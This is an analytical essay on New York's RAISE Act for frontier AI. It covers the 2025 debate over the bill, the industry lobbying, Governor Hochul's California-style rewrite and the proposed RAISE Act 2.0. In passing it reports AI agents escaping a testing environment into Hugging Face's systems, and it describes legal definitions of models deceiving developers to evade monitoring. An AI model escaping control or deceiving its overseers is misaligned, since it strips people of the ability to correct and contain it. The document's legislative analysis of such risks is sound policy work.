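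### Jack Clark and the definitions

Jack Clark's criticism was awkward for the sponsors because he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which had itself warned of the dangers the bill addressed. In a thread on X that June, he wrote that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear for a company to know how to comply, and that a company might get no chance to correct a faulty safety plan before the state took action. He expected the loose definition of a safety incident and the 72-hour deadline to lead to a great many needless reports. He also warned that multimillion-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations" were a real risk to smaller companies.

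Bores replied that "there's a fair amount in this thread that is misleading and/or inflammatory". He objected most to the line about fines and smaller companies, which he said repeated a falsehood that lobbyists were spreading. He wrote that the bill covered only companies that spent over $100 million on the final training runs of frontier models.

The final text before the New York State Assembly supports Bores's account of who was covered. But a company that is rich by ordinary standards can still be small compared with Google. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* noted that a test based on spending could cover a developer with no revenue, and suggested as an example Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's company.

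By switching to fixed limits on fines, the sponsors had also doubled the maximum penalty for a first violation by a company that had spent only $100 million on frontier models.

Anthropic itself later defended using a threshold to exempt small firms, as Bores's bill had done. In August 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it had favored exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or spending, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

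Bores replied that courts typically save the maximum fine for severe violations, and he called Clark's suggestion scaremongering. The bill's text offered a better argument, since it required penalties to be "determined based on severity of the violation". Clark was still correct on a literal reading. The bill set no lower maximum for paperwork failures, so a court could in principle have imposed a $2 million fine for a late annual review. A separate cap for minor breaches would have addressed Clark's objection without weakening the bill much.

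Clark's complaint about incident reports was partly right. Bores pointed out that financial companies already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and that the bill required only a short initial report. The report had to give the date, the reason the incident qualified and a "short and plain statement" of what had happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, estimated that this would take two sentences and thought the bill was "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs.

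So each report would have taken little work to write, but companies might still have had to file a great many. An event qualified only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the bill set no minimum size for the increase. One of the listed events was a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, which AI agents do fairly often. The 72 hours also began once a company knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so it could not wait until it had finished investigating. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised reporting anything doubtful. AI developers also lacked the years of experience that financial companies have had in learning which intrusions count.

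Clark was also right that companies might not get to correct a mistake, though he called the point unclear when the bill plainly gave them no such right. Bores did not dispute this, but argued that enforcement with a "right to cure" would be "effectively toothless", presumably because a company could publish a poor plan, wait to see whether anyone noticed and then fix it without penalty. An honest company trying to meet a vague standard would consider the same right basic fairness. The sponsors could have given companies time to correct a document but made no such allowance for releasing a dangerous model. That choice depends on how much one trusts the companies and the attorney general, and Bores's technical training gave him no special authority on that.

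The bill's vaguest term was "unreasonable risk". *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, correctly objected that the bill offered no examples, metrics or probabilities to define it. But the commentary went too far in concluding that state officials would decide nearly everything. The attorney general could only bring a lawsuit, which a judge would decide. The commentary also misstated the threshold for critical harm as serious injury to 100 million people instead of 100, and described a yearly independent review that the sponsors had already removed.

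Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research group, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", which is a common problem with laws. Courts are used to such words, but a company deciding whether to release a model in New York would have had no earlier case to consult, and Clark could fairly call that a drawback.

### Start-ups and the $100 million total

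The American Innovators Network, which said it spoke for "Little Tech", made the broadest claims about small companies, arguing that regulation would entrench the largest firms. Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) reported that the network launched in April 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and several AI companies.

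The American Innovators Network's most specific argument was that the $100 million threshold covered "the entire life of a company" and all the research that went into its models, "so every startup will eventually be covered". The network made this argument in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a web page urging Hochul to veto the bill.

The total did cover a company's whole life, as Bores had said on The Cognitive Revolution. The rest was wrong, because research, salaries, failed experiments and models below the frontier did not count. A start-up that spent $10 million a year training models with 10^24 operations each would have spent $500 million after 50 years, but its total under the bill would still be zero because none of its models would be a frontier model.

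The network also argued that more companies would reach the threshold as training became more efficient. Efficiency would usually have the opposite effect, because a company that needs fewer operations, or pays less for each one, is less likely to pass 10^26 operations and $100 million. The network also warned about distilled models that cost $5 million, but it overlooked that the $100 million total applied to their developers too.

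A fairer criticism is that the total never reset and was not adjusted for inflation. A company that crossed the threshold once would have remained a large developer even if it later shrank. The rule might eventually have covered some struggling firms, but only those that had already trained frontier models.

The network's petition, *Stop the RAISE Act*, warned that start-ups "still refining their models could be forced to shut down". It attacked version A of the RAISE Act and two other bills together, so it was hard to tell which bill was supposed to have this effect. A memo described in City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) had the same problem. It gave hypothetical cases of students, teachers and people who support victims of domestic violence getting into legal trouble over AI tools. Using an AI tool for schoolwork could not have broken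 the RAISE Act, but the memo also covered other bills with a wider reach.

Bores had an easy reply available but first responded with an insult. He told City & State that nobody should take tech advice from Andreessen Horowitz because it had hired Daniel Penny, whom a jury had acquitted over the death of Jordan Neely on the subway. Gounardes noted that some of the biggest investors in the technology had funded Donald Trump's campaign. Neither remark addressed whether the bill covered start-ups.

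### Open-weight models

Start-ups had a better argument, which was that the bill could hurt them even if they never became large developers subject to it. Many build their products on open-weight models that larger companies give away. If the bill discouraged Meta from publishing its next model, New York start-ups would lose a model they could have used for free.

The AI Alliance (2025), a group of technology companies and universities that promotes open-source AI, wrote to legislative leaders on June 10. It argued that developers could not predict every use of a published model, and that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on large open-weight models in New York.

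A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can check every request for signs that someone is designing a pathogen, block the answers and close the account. If it finds a flaw after release, it can change the model or withdraw it.

A company that publishes the weights gives up all of this. The weights are files that anybody can copy and run on their own hardware, so the company cannot see what people ask the model. Taking down the download link does not delete the copies people have already made. The license can forbid work on weapons, but the company would have no reliable way to know if someone ignored it.

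The built-in safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the published weights can undo this with further training. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, gave the example of Llama Guard, a separate filter that Meta offers with its models and that users can leave off. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do almost all of its safety work before release. Labenz hoped that researchers would learn to make models without dangerous knowledge of virology, for instance, but he did not think the methods were ready.

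The AI Alliance was factually correct about published weights. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill was "agnostic" about open and closed models. A developer could monitor its platform, limit powerful features to customers whose identity it had checked, or publish the weights, as long as it considered the risks of its choice.

The bill's wording partly supports him. It had no special rule for open weights, and "deploy" covered using a model and making it available for others to use, modify or copy. The required cybersecurity applied only to models "within the large developer's control", so a company would not have had to guard copies on other people's computers. The company would have had to report incidents only once it learned of them, and the bill did not require it to look for them.

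Developers could choose their own tests and safeguards, but they also had to satisfy a ban on unreasonable risk that the state would enforce. In their tests, they had to consider whether people could misuse or modify the model, or combine it with other software, in ways that would increase the risk of critical harm. The bill's wording was neutral, but in practice it would have been stricter on open-weight models. For example, if a model could give a novice serious help in making a pathogen once its refusals were removed, a company might lawfully offer it through a closely monitored service but break the law by publishing its weights.

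Labenz made this point to Bores, who did not really deny it. Bores asked whether there was any ability that should not be open to everyone, such as producing powerful bioweapons. Anyone who answers yes accepts that some models should stay closed and can only dispute where to draw the line. This was a much better defense than claiming the bill was neutral, because it gives a reason for treating open and closed releases differently instead of denying the difference. Bores also said he did not want to shut down open-source development, and that the legislature could change the law if it did.

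The AI Alliance had a weaker argument when it wrote that the bill made developers liable for harms "they cannot prevent". The bill created no right for victims to sue, and version B, printed the day before the letter, excluded harm caused by other people that the developer could not reasonably have prevented or reduced. The Alliance called concepts such as foreseeability untested. American injury law has long used these concepts, though courts had not yet applied them to AI models.

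The letter seems to refer to this new wording, which was much closer to the Alliance's position than the looser test in version A, as printed by the New York State Senate.

The bill left serious uncertainty about whether developers had to keep a model's weights private. If somebody used a published model in an attack, the attorney general could argue that keeping the weights private was a reasonable security measure. On that reading, a developer could have prevented almost any harm from an open-weight model by not publishing it. The developer's lawyers would answer that the bill expressly anticipated models that others could copy and modify. The risk of that dispute alone might have made a company like Meta hesitate.

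Even so, "de facto ban" was an exaggeration. A rule against releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk would ban all large open-weight models only if every one of them posed such a risk, and the AI Alliance did not believe that. The underlying disagreement was about how much extra danger is worth accepting for free access to powerful models, and engineers could disagree about that even if they agreed about everything published weights make possible.

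### Compute as a measure of danger

The AI Alliance also called the training-compute threshold "arbitrary" and wrote that the bill had "become obsolete before it is even voted on". It argued that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less compute, and that small models already competed with the largest ones.

The critics' technical case was strongest on this objection. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, had made a more careful version of the argument in comments on a draft report for California. It argued that a fixed threshold may miss smaller models that have become dangerous, and may also keep covering large models long after experience has shown they are manageable. LawAI concluded that lawmakers would have to update any threshold.

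Bores had addressed distillation, and version A had added a duty to test what a model could do with more computing power. But that duty applied only to models already above the threshold. If a company had matched a frontier model's abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations and without distillation, it would have had no obligations under the bill, however dangerous its model. The bill also gave no agency the power to adjust the threshold. Bores replied that the legislature can always revisit a law, which is true, but legislators would have to notice the problem and find time to address it.

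But the AI Alliance drew the wrong conclusion from this. The obvious remedy would extend the bill to the start-ups the Alliance wanted to protect, and Newsom's similar objection to SB 1047 had the same problem. The bill also used compute only as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler had advised, and relied on tests to find the danger. Its real fault was that it provided no way to update the filter.

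### Regulating misuse instead of models

Some opponents thought the state should not regulate models at all. R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, the May letter complaining of "unworkable burdens", had signatories including the free-market R Street Institute, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Business Software Alliance. They wanted the state to target specific misuse of AI and enforce its existing laws.

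The letter described the bill as introduced, and much of its detail was soon out of date. It objected to the yearly audits and the fines based on compute spending, both of which the sponsors had removed by June 9. Bores said the sponsors dropped the audits because industry refused to accept them, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. The letter also warned that developers might need approval before releasing a model. Under the bill as passed, they had to send the state their safety plan but did not have to wait for an answer.

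The main argument, which does not depend on those details, is that a general-purpose model can help a chemistry student and a poisoner with nearly the same answer, and the poisoner is the one who chooses to do harm. A law against the harmful act applies whatever the size of the model, so it needs no compute threshold. Rinehart, whose estimate of compliance costs Bores had quoted on the floor, similarly thought it a mistake to treat models as "the key leverage point".

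Punishing misuse is a sensible way to regulate most harms, and Bores used this approach in other bills, but it works poorly for the harms in the RAISE Act. Criminal penalties come after the crime and deter people who fear being caught, so they would do little to prevent a biological attack by someone willing to die. A developer can test for the danger and address it before release. The definition of critical harm also included crimes that a model commits with "no meaningful human intervention", and in those cases there might be nobody to prosecute for misuse.

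New York could take both approaches. The bill left all other laws in force and let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

The coalition's letter compared the bill to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. The bill's test for harm by other people was closer to the actual rule for manufacturers, who are responsible only for some accidents, such as those caused by a defective design. The coalition made a better point when it asked why the state would exempt academic projects if the models were so dangerous. Bores had explained that universities lack the commercial pressure to skip safety work. That is reasonable as an account of their incentives, but thieves could do as much damage with a university's model as with a company's. The exemption was tolerable mainly because universities were unlikely to spend $100 million on training frontier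 models.

The law professor Peter Salib was puzzled by a different group of opponents. His *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?* answered Kevin Frazier's article against the RAISE Act on the legal site Lawfare. Salib, who described himself as generally skeptical of AI regulation, observed that several writers accepted that AI might soon cause mass-casualty disasters and that narrow laws against them were necessary, but opposed each narrow law that came up. They may simply have found real faults in each one. Still, a critic who accepts the danger ought to say which bill would be acceptable. Clark did so at least in outline, saying he wanted state bills to focus narrowly on transparency and, ideally, a single rule for the country.

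### The companies' own words

Gounardes and Bores preferred to answer the industry with its own statements. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". He said he had tried to "flash the warning lights" and that "the world is not taking us seriously". In a July 31 statement, *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes, 2025), the sponsors argued that Altman and other AI leaders "are making the case for us".

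This was a useful reply to the R Street coalition, which had called the bill premature and its benefits speculative. Altman could see his company's test results before the public did, so his opinion on the danger deserved some weight. But he also stood to gain if people believed his products were powerful. And warning about a risk is different from endorsing this bill's definitions or fines, though the statement's title called for passing the RAISE Act as if that followed from his warning.

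The statement also accused big technology companies and venture capitalists of a "disinformation campaign". The accusation had some basis, since the network had falsely claimed that every start-up would eventually be covered. It would have been unfair to Clark, who was right that the bill lacked a right to cure and defined incidents loosely.

The sponsors found stronger evidence in the European Union's code of practice. After dozens of developers agreed to follow it, Gounardes and Bores said in their August statement that the claim that leading developers could not follow such rules "was always a lie". The European rules also have a lower threshold, set at a tenth of the training computation in New York's.

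The code was only a partial answer to the objections. Companies may have signed it because they found its wording clearer than New York's, or because European law gave them good reasons to. It also did little to settle the argument over open weights, because Meta, the American company with the most at stake in it, had refused to sign.

In October Bores told Transformer that the bill came out of the companies' failure to live up to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House. He said they were not doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety cards, the documents that report how a model performed in tests. In August he had presented the companies as proof that the rules were feasible, and now he was arguing that their conduct made the rules necessary. The two arguments are compatible, because a company can be capable of following such rules and still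 not do so when a competitor is about to launch.

### The lobbying campaign

Calls for a veto began within days of the vote. The Chamber of Progress said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups and complained that legislators had rushed it, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Transformer pointed out that it had been covering the bill since January. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also asked for a veto. Bores claimed that Andreessen Horowitz was calling New York's members of Congress to get them to speak out.

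By August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) was treating the bill as a test of venture capitalists' growing power in state politics. According to state records that Transformer reviewed that fall, the American Innovators Network had lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, including one for "hyperlocal activation services" such as recruiting local supporters and organizing petitions. The network had also spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Since late June, its Google ads had appeared more than 6 million times and its Facebook ads around 2 million times, some with a form letter to the governor. The spending was tiny for the network's investors, but it bought a lot of attention for a state bill that few voters had heard of.

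Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Gounardes said the lobbying was the most intense he had seen since social media companies fought his bill on children's feeds.

Bores was angriest at the venture capitalists. He told Transformer that he had shared drafts well before introducing the bill and that some groups had given "very substantive engagement". He said certain California venture capital groups had declined to suggest changes and were now among those spending the most to defeat the bill. He compared them to tobacco and oil companies that had lost the debate and wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". His complaint about the missing feedback is reasonable if his account is accurate. But the critics were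 right about the weaknesses of compute thresholds and the burden on open weights, so they had not lost the whole debate.

Transformer cited polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. Geoffrey Hinton had endorsed it, and more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign it without changes.

The AI Alliance began its own ads on November 23, under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". In the Verge article *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, Field (2025) estimated from Meta's public ad records that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. In the ads, the Alliance warned that the bill would slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in New York, but did not explain how duties on a handful of very large developers would do that.

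The AI Alliance's members include Meta, IBM, Intel and Hugging Face, but also New York University, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern and Cornell, where Bores had once been a trustee. Field asked the universities whether they knew they were part of a campaign against the bill. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by publication. Nobody has established that any of the universities approved the ads, paid for them or knew about them, so the headline overstated the evidence when it called universities "part of the push against" the bill. Their names did make the Alliance look less like an industry lobby, even though the bill exempted their academic research.

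By then Leading the Future, a super PAC with some of the same backers as the American Innovators Network, was running ads against Bores himself. The network softened its tone after Hochul signed the bill in December with her amendments agreed. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, its executive director, Vanessa Day, wrote that the network ultimately shared the law's intent and appreciated the governor's changes, but still worried that small developers would face different rules in every state.

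## December 2025 to December 2026: the amended law and a proposed successor

On December 9, 2025, Governor Hochul returned the RAISE Act with the sponsors' text crossed out. The replacement was almost word for word SB 53, the frontier AI law California had adopted that September, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Hochul gave no public explanation, but *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) suggests that California's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Legislators objected to the extent of the changes. The settlement Hochul signed on December 19 was based on SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a state office, more detailed safety plans and higher fines for repeat violations.

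The sponsors could not easily attack the California text because, when Newsom signed it, they had called it "groundbreaking" and compared their own bill to it (Gounardes and Bores, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*).

### What survived of the June text

The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the article that both houses passed in June and adds a new one with the same name. Its drafting number follows the earlier bill's, going from 15 to 16, but most of its text comes from California's law. For instance, it replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", and its definition of that term opens with the same words as the definition in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

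The amended law includes some of the sponsors' legal and administrative provisions nearly unchanged, such as the exemption for university research, the bar on private lawsuits, the 72-hour deadline, and the rule that the law applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. It also keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but California had that too. It drops the distillation clause and the duty to test whether a model becomes more dangerous with more computing power, which were the parts that had most needed an understanding of machine learning. Bores's 90 minutes on the Assembly floor are now a poor guide to the law because the legislature has since replaced the definitions he was explaining.

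| Provision | Bill as passed | California's SB 53 | Amended law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Companies that spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Same as California |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Over 10^26 operations | Same as California |
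| Distilled models | Covered if they cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Ban on deploying models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety plan | Must describe testing "in detail" | Must describe the company's approach | Must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic |
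| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Who is covered

The switch from spending to revenue mostly helps well-funded companies that have little to sell yet. Suppose a start-up has spent $300 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has earned nothing. Under the June bill it would have been a large developer, subject to all the duties. Under the amended law it is a "frontier developer", which must report serious incidents and publish a short notice with each new model, giving facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but doesn't need a safety plan. The attorney general can seek fines only against large developers, so these lighter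 duties have no stated penalty.

The change makes little difference to companies like Google and Meta, whose revenues are far above $500 million. Revenue is easier to check than compute cost, which the June bill let developers estimate for themselves.

The new definition of a frontier model is wider in two respects. It has no minimum cost, so models will not fall outside the law as computing prices drop. It also expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, an increasingly important stage, toward the 10^26 operations. California's wording was technically better than Bores's on this point.

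Removing the distillation clause, by contrast, narrows the law's coverage. If a company distills a frontier model using 10^25 operations at a cost of $20 million, the result could have been a frontier model under the June bill. Now it falls outside the definition because it used only a tenth of the threshold amount of compute. Axios' source described this as dropping requirements for future models from foreign companies like DeepSeek. The change also frees American developers from publishing risk assessments for the smaller, cheaper models they distill from their own largest ones.

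### A lower harm threshold and no ban

The harm threshold looks stricter because it fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Blumencranz's hypothetical crash of a plane with 87 passengers would now count if a model's actions, taken without meaningful human oversight, amounted to murder. The amended law also explicitly covers cyberattacks, which Bores had thought his original bill left out, and adds models that evade their developer's control.

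The amended law also dropped the "probable consequence" test for harm by other people, a concession the sponsors had made in June. Instead, the developer's model has to "materially contribute" to the harm by giving expert-level help with the weapon, which is much easier to show. Other parts of the definition are narrower. The damage has to come from a single incident, a fall in a company's share price does not count, and the crimes a model might commit by itself are limited to cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft.

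All this matters less because the amended law dropped the ban on unreasonable risk. The June bill's definition of critical harm helped determine which models a company could not release, while the amended law's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a company must write about and which disasters it must report.

Without the ban, a company can release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as its safety plan allows the release. The company must follow its plan, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. But the company writes the plan and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under an equivalent law, the cigarette company in Bores's tobacco comparison would have to publish a summary of its cancer research and could not lie about the results, but it could keep selling cigarettes.

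The June bill prohibited false statements only in the documents it required. The amended law prohibits any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, which would seem to include an executive's remarks in an interview. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Deleting the ban also resolved the Reason Foundation's objection to the term "unreasonable risk" and most of the AI Alliance's argument about open-weight models. A company that publishes a model's weights must now explain its risk assessment, but the state cannot punish it under this law simply for creating too much risk.

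The amended law also narrows "deploy" to making a model available to somebody outside the company, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff is no longer deploying it. The safety plan must still cover internal use. Unlike the June bill, the amended law also normally requires a large developer to send the state a quarterly summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use.

The sponsors' main improvement to California's rules on safety plans is the phrase "in detail". If a plan promised to consult outside experts "where appropriate", a company could defend that as a description of its approach, which is what California requires, but would have more trouble calling it a detailed account of how it uses third parties. In June the sponsors dropped a requirement that outsiders be able to tell easily whether a company had followed its plan, and requiring detail partly makes up for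 that. But a detailed plan can still be weak, and developers no longer have to keep test records good enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

### Faster reports of fewer incidents

The sponsors emphasized the 72-hour deadline. Their press release on the signing, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, contrasted it with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, which mentioned only the first trigger. Without the second, a company could delay a report by putting off its conclusion.

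But the amended law also narrowed what counts as an incident, and this probably matters more than the deadline. The June bill covered near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights by a foreign government. Under the amended law, a company has to report such a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

Loss of control over a model has the same condition. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reporting such deception is sensible, but a company's lawyers could dispute nearly every part of this definition.

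In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, as Fox-Sowell reported in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The June bill would very likely have treated this as an incident, since the agents acted in a way nobody had requested and the controls failed. But under the amended law, an escape that injured nobody and fell short of a catastrophe would count only if it met the test for deception.

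The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) emphasized. The June bill had no such exemption. The state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2028. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

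### The new office and smaller fines

The amended law creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services. The June bill did not include this office, and California has no equivalent. Large developers fund it through a levy. They must also register with it and disclose their main owners, or pay $1,000 a day. The department was a natural place for the office because it wrote the 2017 cybersecurity rules that Bores had often cited as a precedent.

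DIGIT's most useful power is to make rules. It can consider new reporting and publication requirements, so it could ask companies to publish what they learned after an incident. It cannot bring back the ban or change the compute threshold, but from 2028 it must send the legislature an annual report with any changes it recommends. The June bill did not include such a review.

How well this works will depend on the staff. DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on November 10, less than two months before companies had to register. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither New York's law nor California's explains how officials should analyze the reports they receive.

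The amended law cut the maximum fines by 90%. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that could count as a large developer, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation and 0.6% for a later one. The amounts are trivial for the leading companies. The cut largely addresses Jack Clark's complaint about multimillion-dollar fines for technical mistakes, but it strengthens Labenz's worry that a company might simply pay the fine.

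The June bill also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop breaking the law. The amended law mentions only monetary penalties. This change may matter less than it appears to, because the attorney general has a general power to seek such orders against businesses that repeatedly act illegally.

### "Most comprehensive" or watered down

In the January issue of his newsletter, *The Bores Brief*, Bores (2026) called the RAISE Act "the most comprehensive AI transparency and safety law in the country" and assured constituents that it was "tightly scoped" to the largest systems. In its headline on the signing, City & State called the rules "watered down" but credited lawmakers with some wins. The Verge called the bill "defanged" in its headline.

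Bores was comparing the amended law with other states' laws, while critics were comparing it with the June bill. In January, the only other such state law was California's. New York's was somewhat stronger, with faster reporting, a dedicated office and higher fines for repeat violations, though it lacked California's new protections for whistleblowers. The amendments removed the one rule in the June bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, along with most reporting of near misses. Critics were right that these were large losses, and the better wording elsewhere does not make up for them. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, one of three that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, so Bores's claim would need checking again.

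Phillips-Robins and Singer thought the similarity to California's law was valuable because companies would not face conflicting state rules. Bores had copied a California law for his bill on employee inventions for the same reason. The similarity also limits how much New York's law adds. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so most large developers will have had a year's practice writing these documents before New York's law applies.

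### Enactment and the federal threat

The Senate passed the amendments on January 28, 2026, and the Assembly on March 11. Hochul signed them on March 27 as chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state's published code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

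The June bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which was March 19. Read literally, that provision put Bores's original text, including its ban, in force for eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. This was too short a time to have much practical effect.

The federal government was the greater threat to the law. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would act against state AI laws. Gounardes and Bores said that day that the planned order would give technology billionaires "exactly what they want". Trump issued the order three days later, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In January, the department set up a task force to do so.

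An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration would need an act of Congress, a court ruling, or a federal rule that Congress had authorized. Trump's order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules, but Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority. They also note that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not. Hochul's rewrite may therefore have made the RAISE Act a less attractive target. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a federal lawsuit against the act.

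Congress could still override the law, though that now looks less likely. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill to block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December Trahan had a revised frontier AI bill, one of three before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that none of the three would override stronger state laws. If a federal reporting rule is adopted, DIGIT can accept compliance with it in place of New York's incident-reporting rule, as long as the federal rule is at least about as strict.

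### The RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes began trying to restore the lost provisions within two months of the amendments. On May 15, 2026, he introduced a bill to have third parties verify developers' compliance, and Jordan Wright, a Democrat from Harlem, sponsored it in the Assembly, according to Smith Moses (2026). Another bill that month would have told the new office to set minimum standards for safety plans to prevent "unreasonable levels" of catastrophic risk, according to the New York State Senate. This was close to the deleted ban, but a regulator would have written the standards in advance, giving companies a better idea of what "unreasonable" meant.

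At the end of October, Gounardes and Wright introduced a much more ambitious bill, S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. "It's time to rein in the AI arms race," Gounardes said in a statement that Fox-Sowell quotes, adding that the public could not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

The bill would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on developing their models over three years. This restores a spending test, so a rich laboratory with no products would no longer escape the main duties. Unlike Bores's test, which counted lifetime spending, it would also eventually stop covering a company that cut its spending far enough. But the threshold is much higher than the old $100 million and would leave out some developers that the June bill covered.

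Covered companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated and on their computing resources. The concern is that models could help build better models faster than anyone can test them. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that the race between companies was already outpacing the science of making their systems safe. The reports would give the state some warning, but there is no agreed way to measure automation. A company could measure the share of its code that models write, the share of experiments they run, or the staff hours they save, and get very different answers. The state would have to specify the measure for the figures to be comparable.

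A company would also have 72 hours to report a significant rise in a model's risk or in the automation of its research. Unlike the amended law's incident rule, this requirement would generally apply even if no one had been hurt. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reports that companies would also need a new risk assessment every 90 days.

State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate the companies' safety practices and risk assessments. This revives the outside audit that the sponsors gave up in 2025, but adds state licensing, which Bores had not wanted. Snyder's account of the Hugging Face case supports the newer approach, since he said outside researchers investigating it got limited access to company information and only a few days to work. Licensed examiners with a legal right of access could do better, though a license would not by itself make them independent of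 a company that chose and paid them. It has also become harder for the industry to keep refusing audits. Hashim and colleagues reported in December that the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

The most radical provision would let DIGIT limit the computing power a company uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Bores's bill had used compute only as a measure. A limit would directly affect the speed of development, unlike a safety plan, but it would be hard for one state to enforce. Many of the data centers are outside New York, and a company would surely argue that the Constitution does not let New York control what it does in Texas. The attorney general could also ask a court to restrict a model's deployment inside New York, a power that is easier to defend legally.

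The penalties would also be much higher, at up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A first violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under the amended law.

Bores is not a sponsor of the RAISE Act 2.0, and there is no public evidence that he helped draft it. He and Kristen Gonzalez sponsored a different AI law to restrict companion chatbots for minors, which Hochul signed on October 28.

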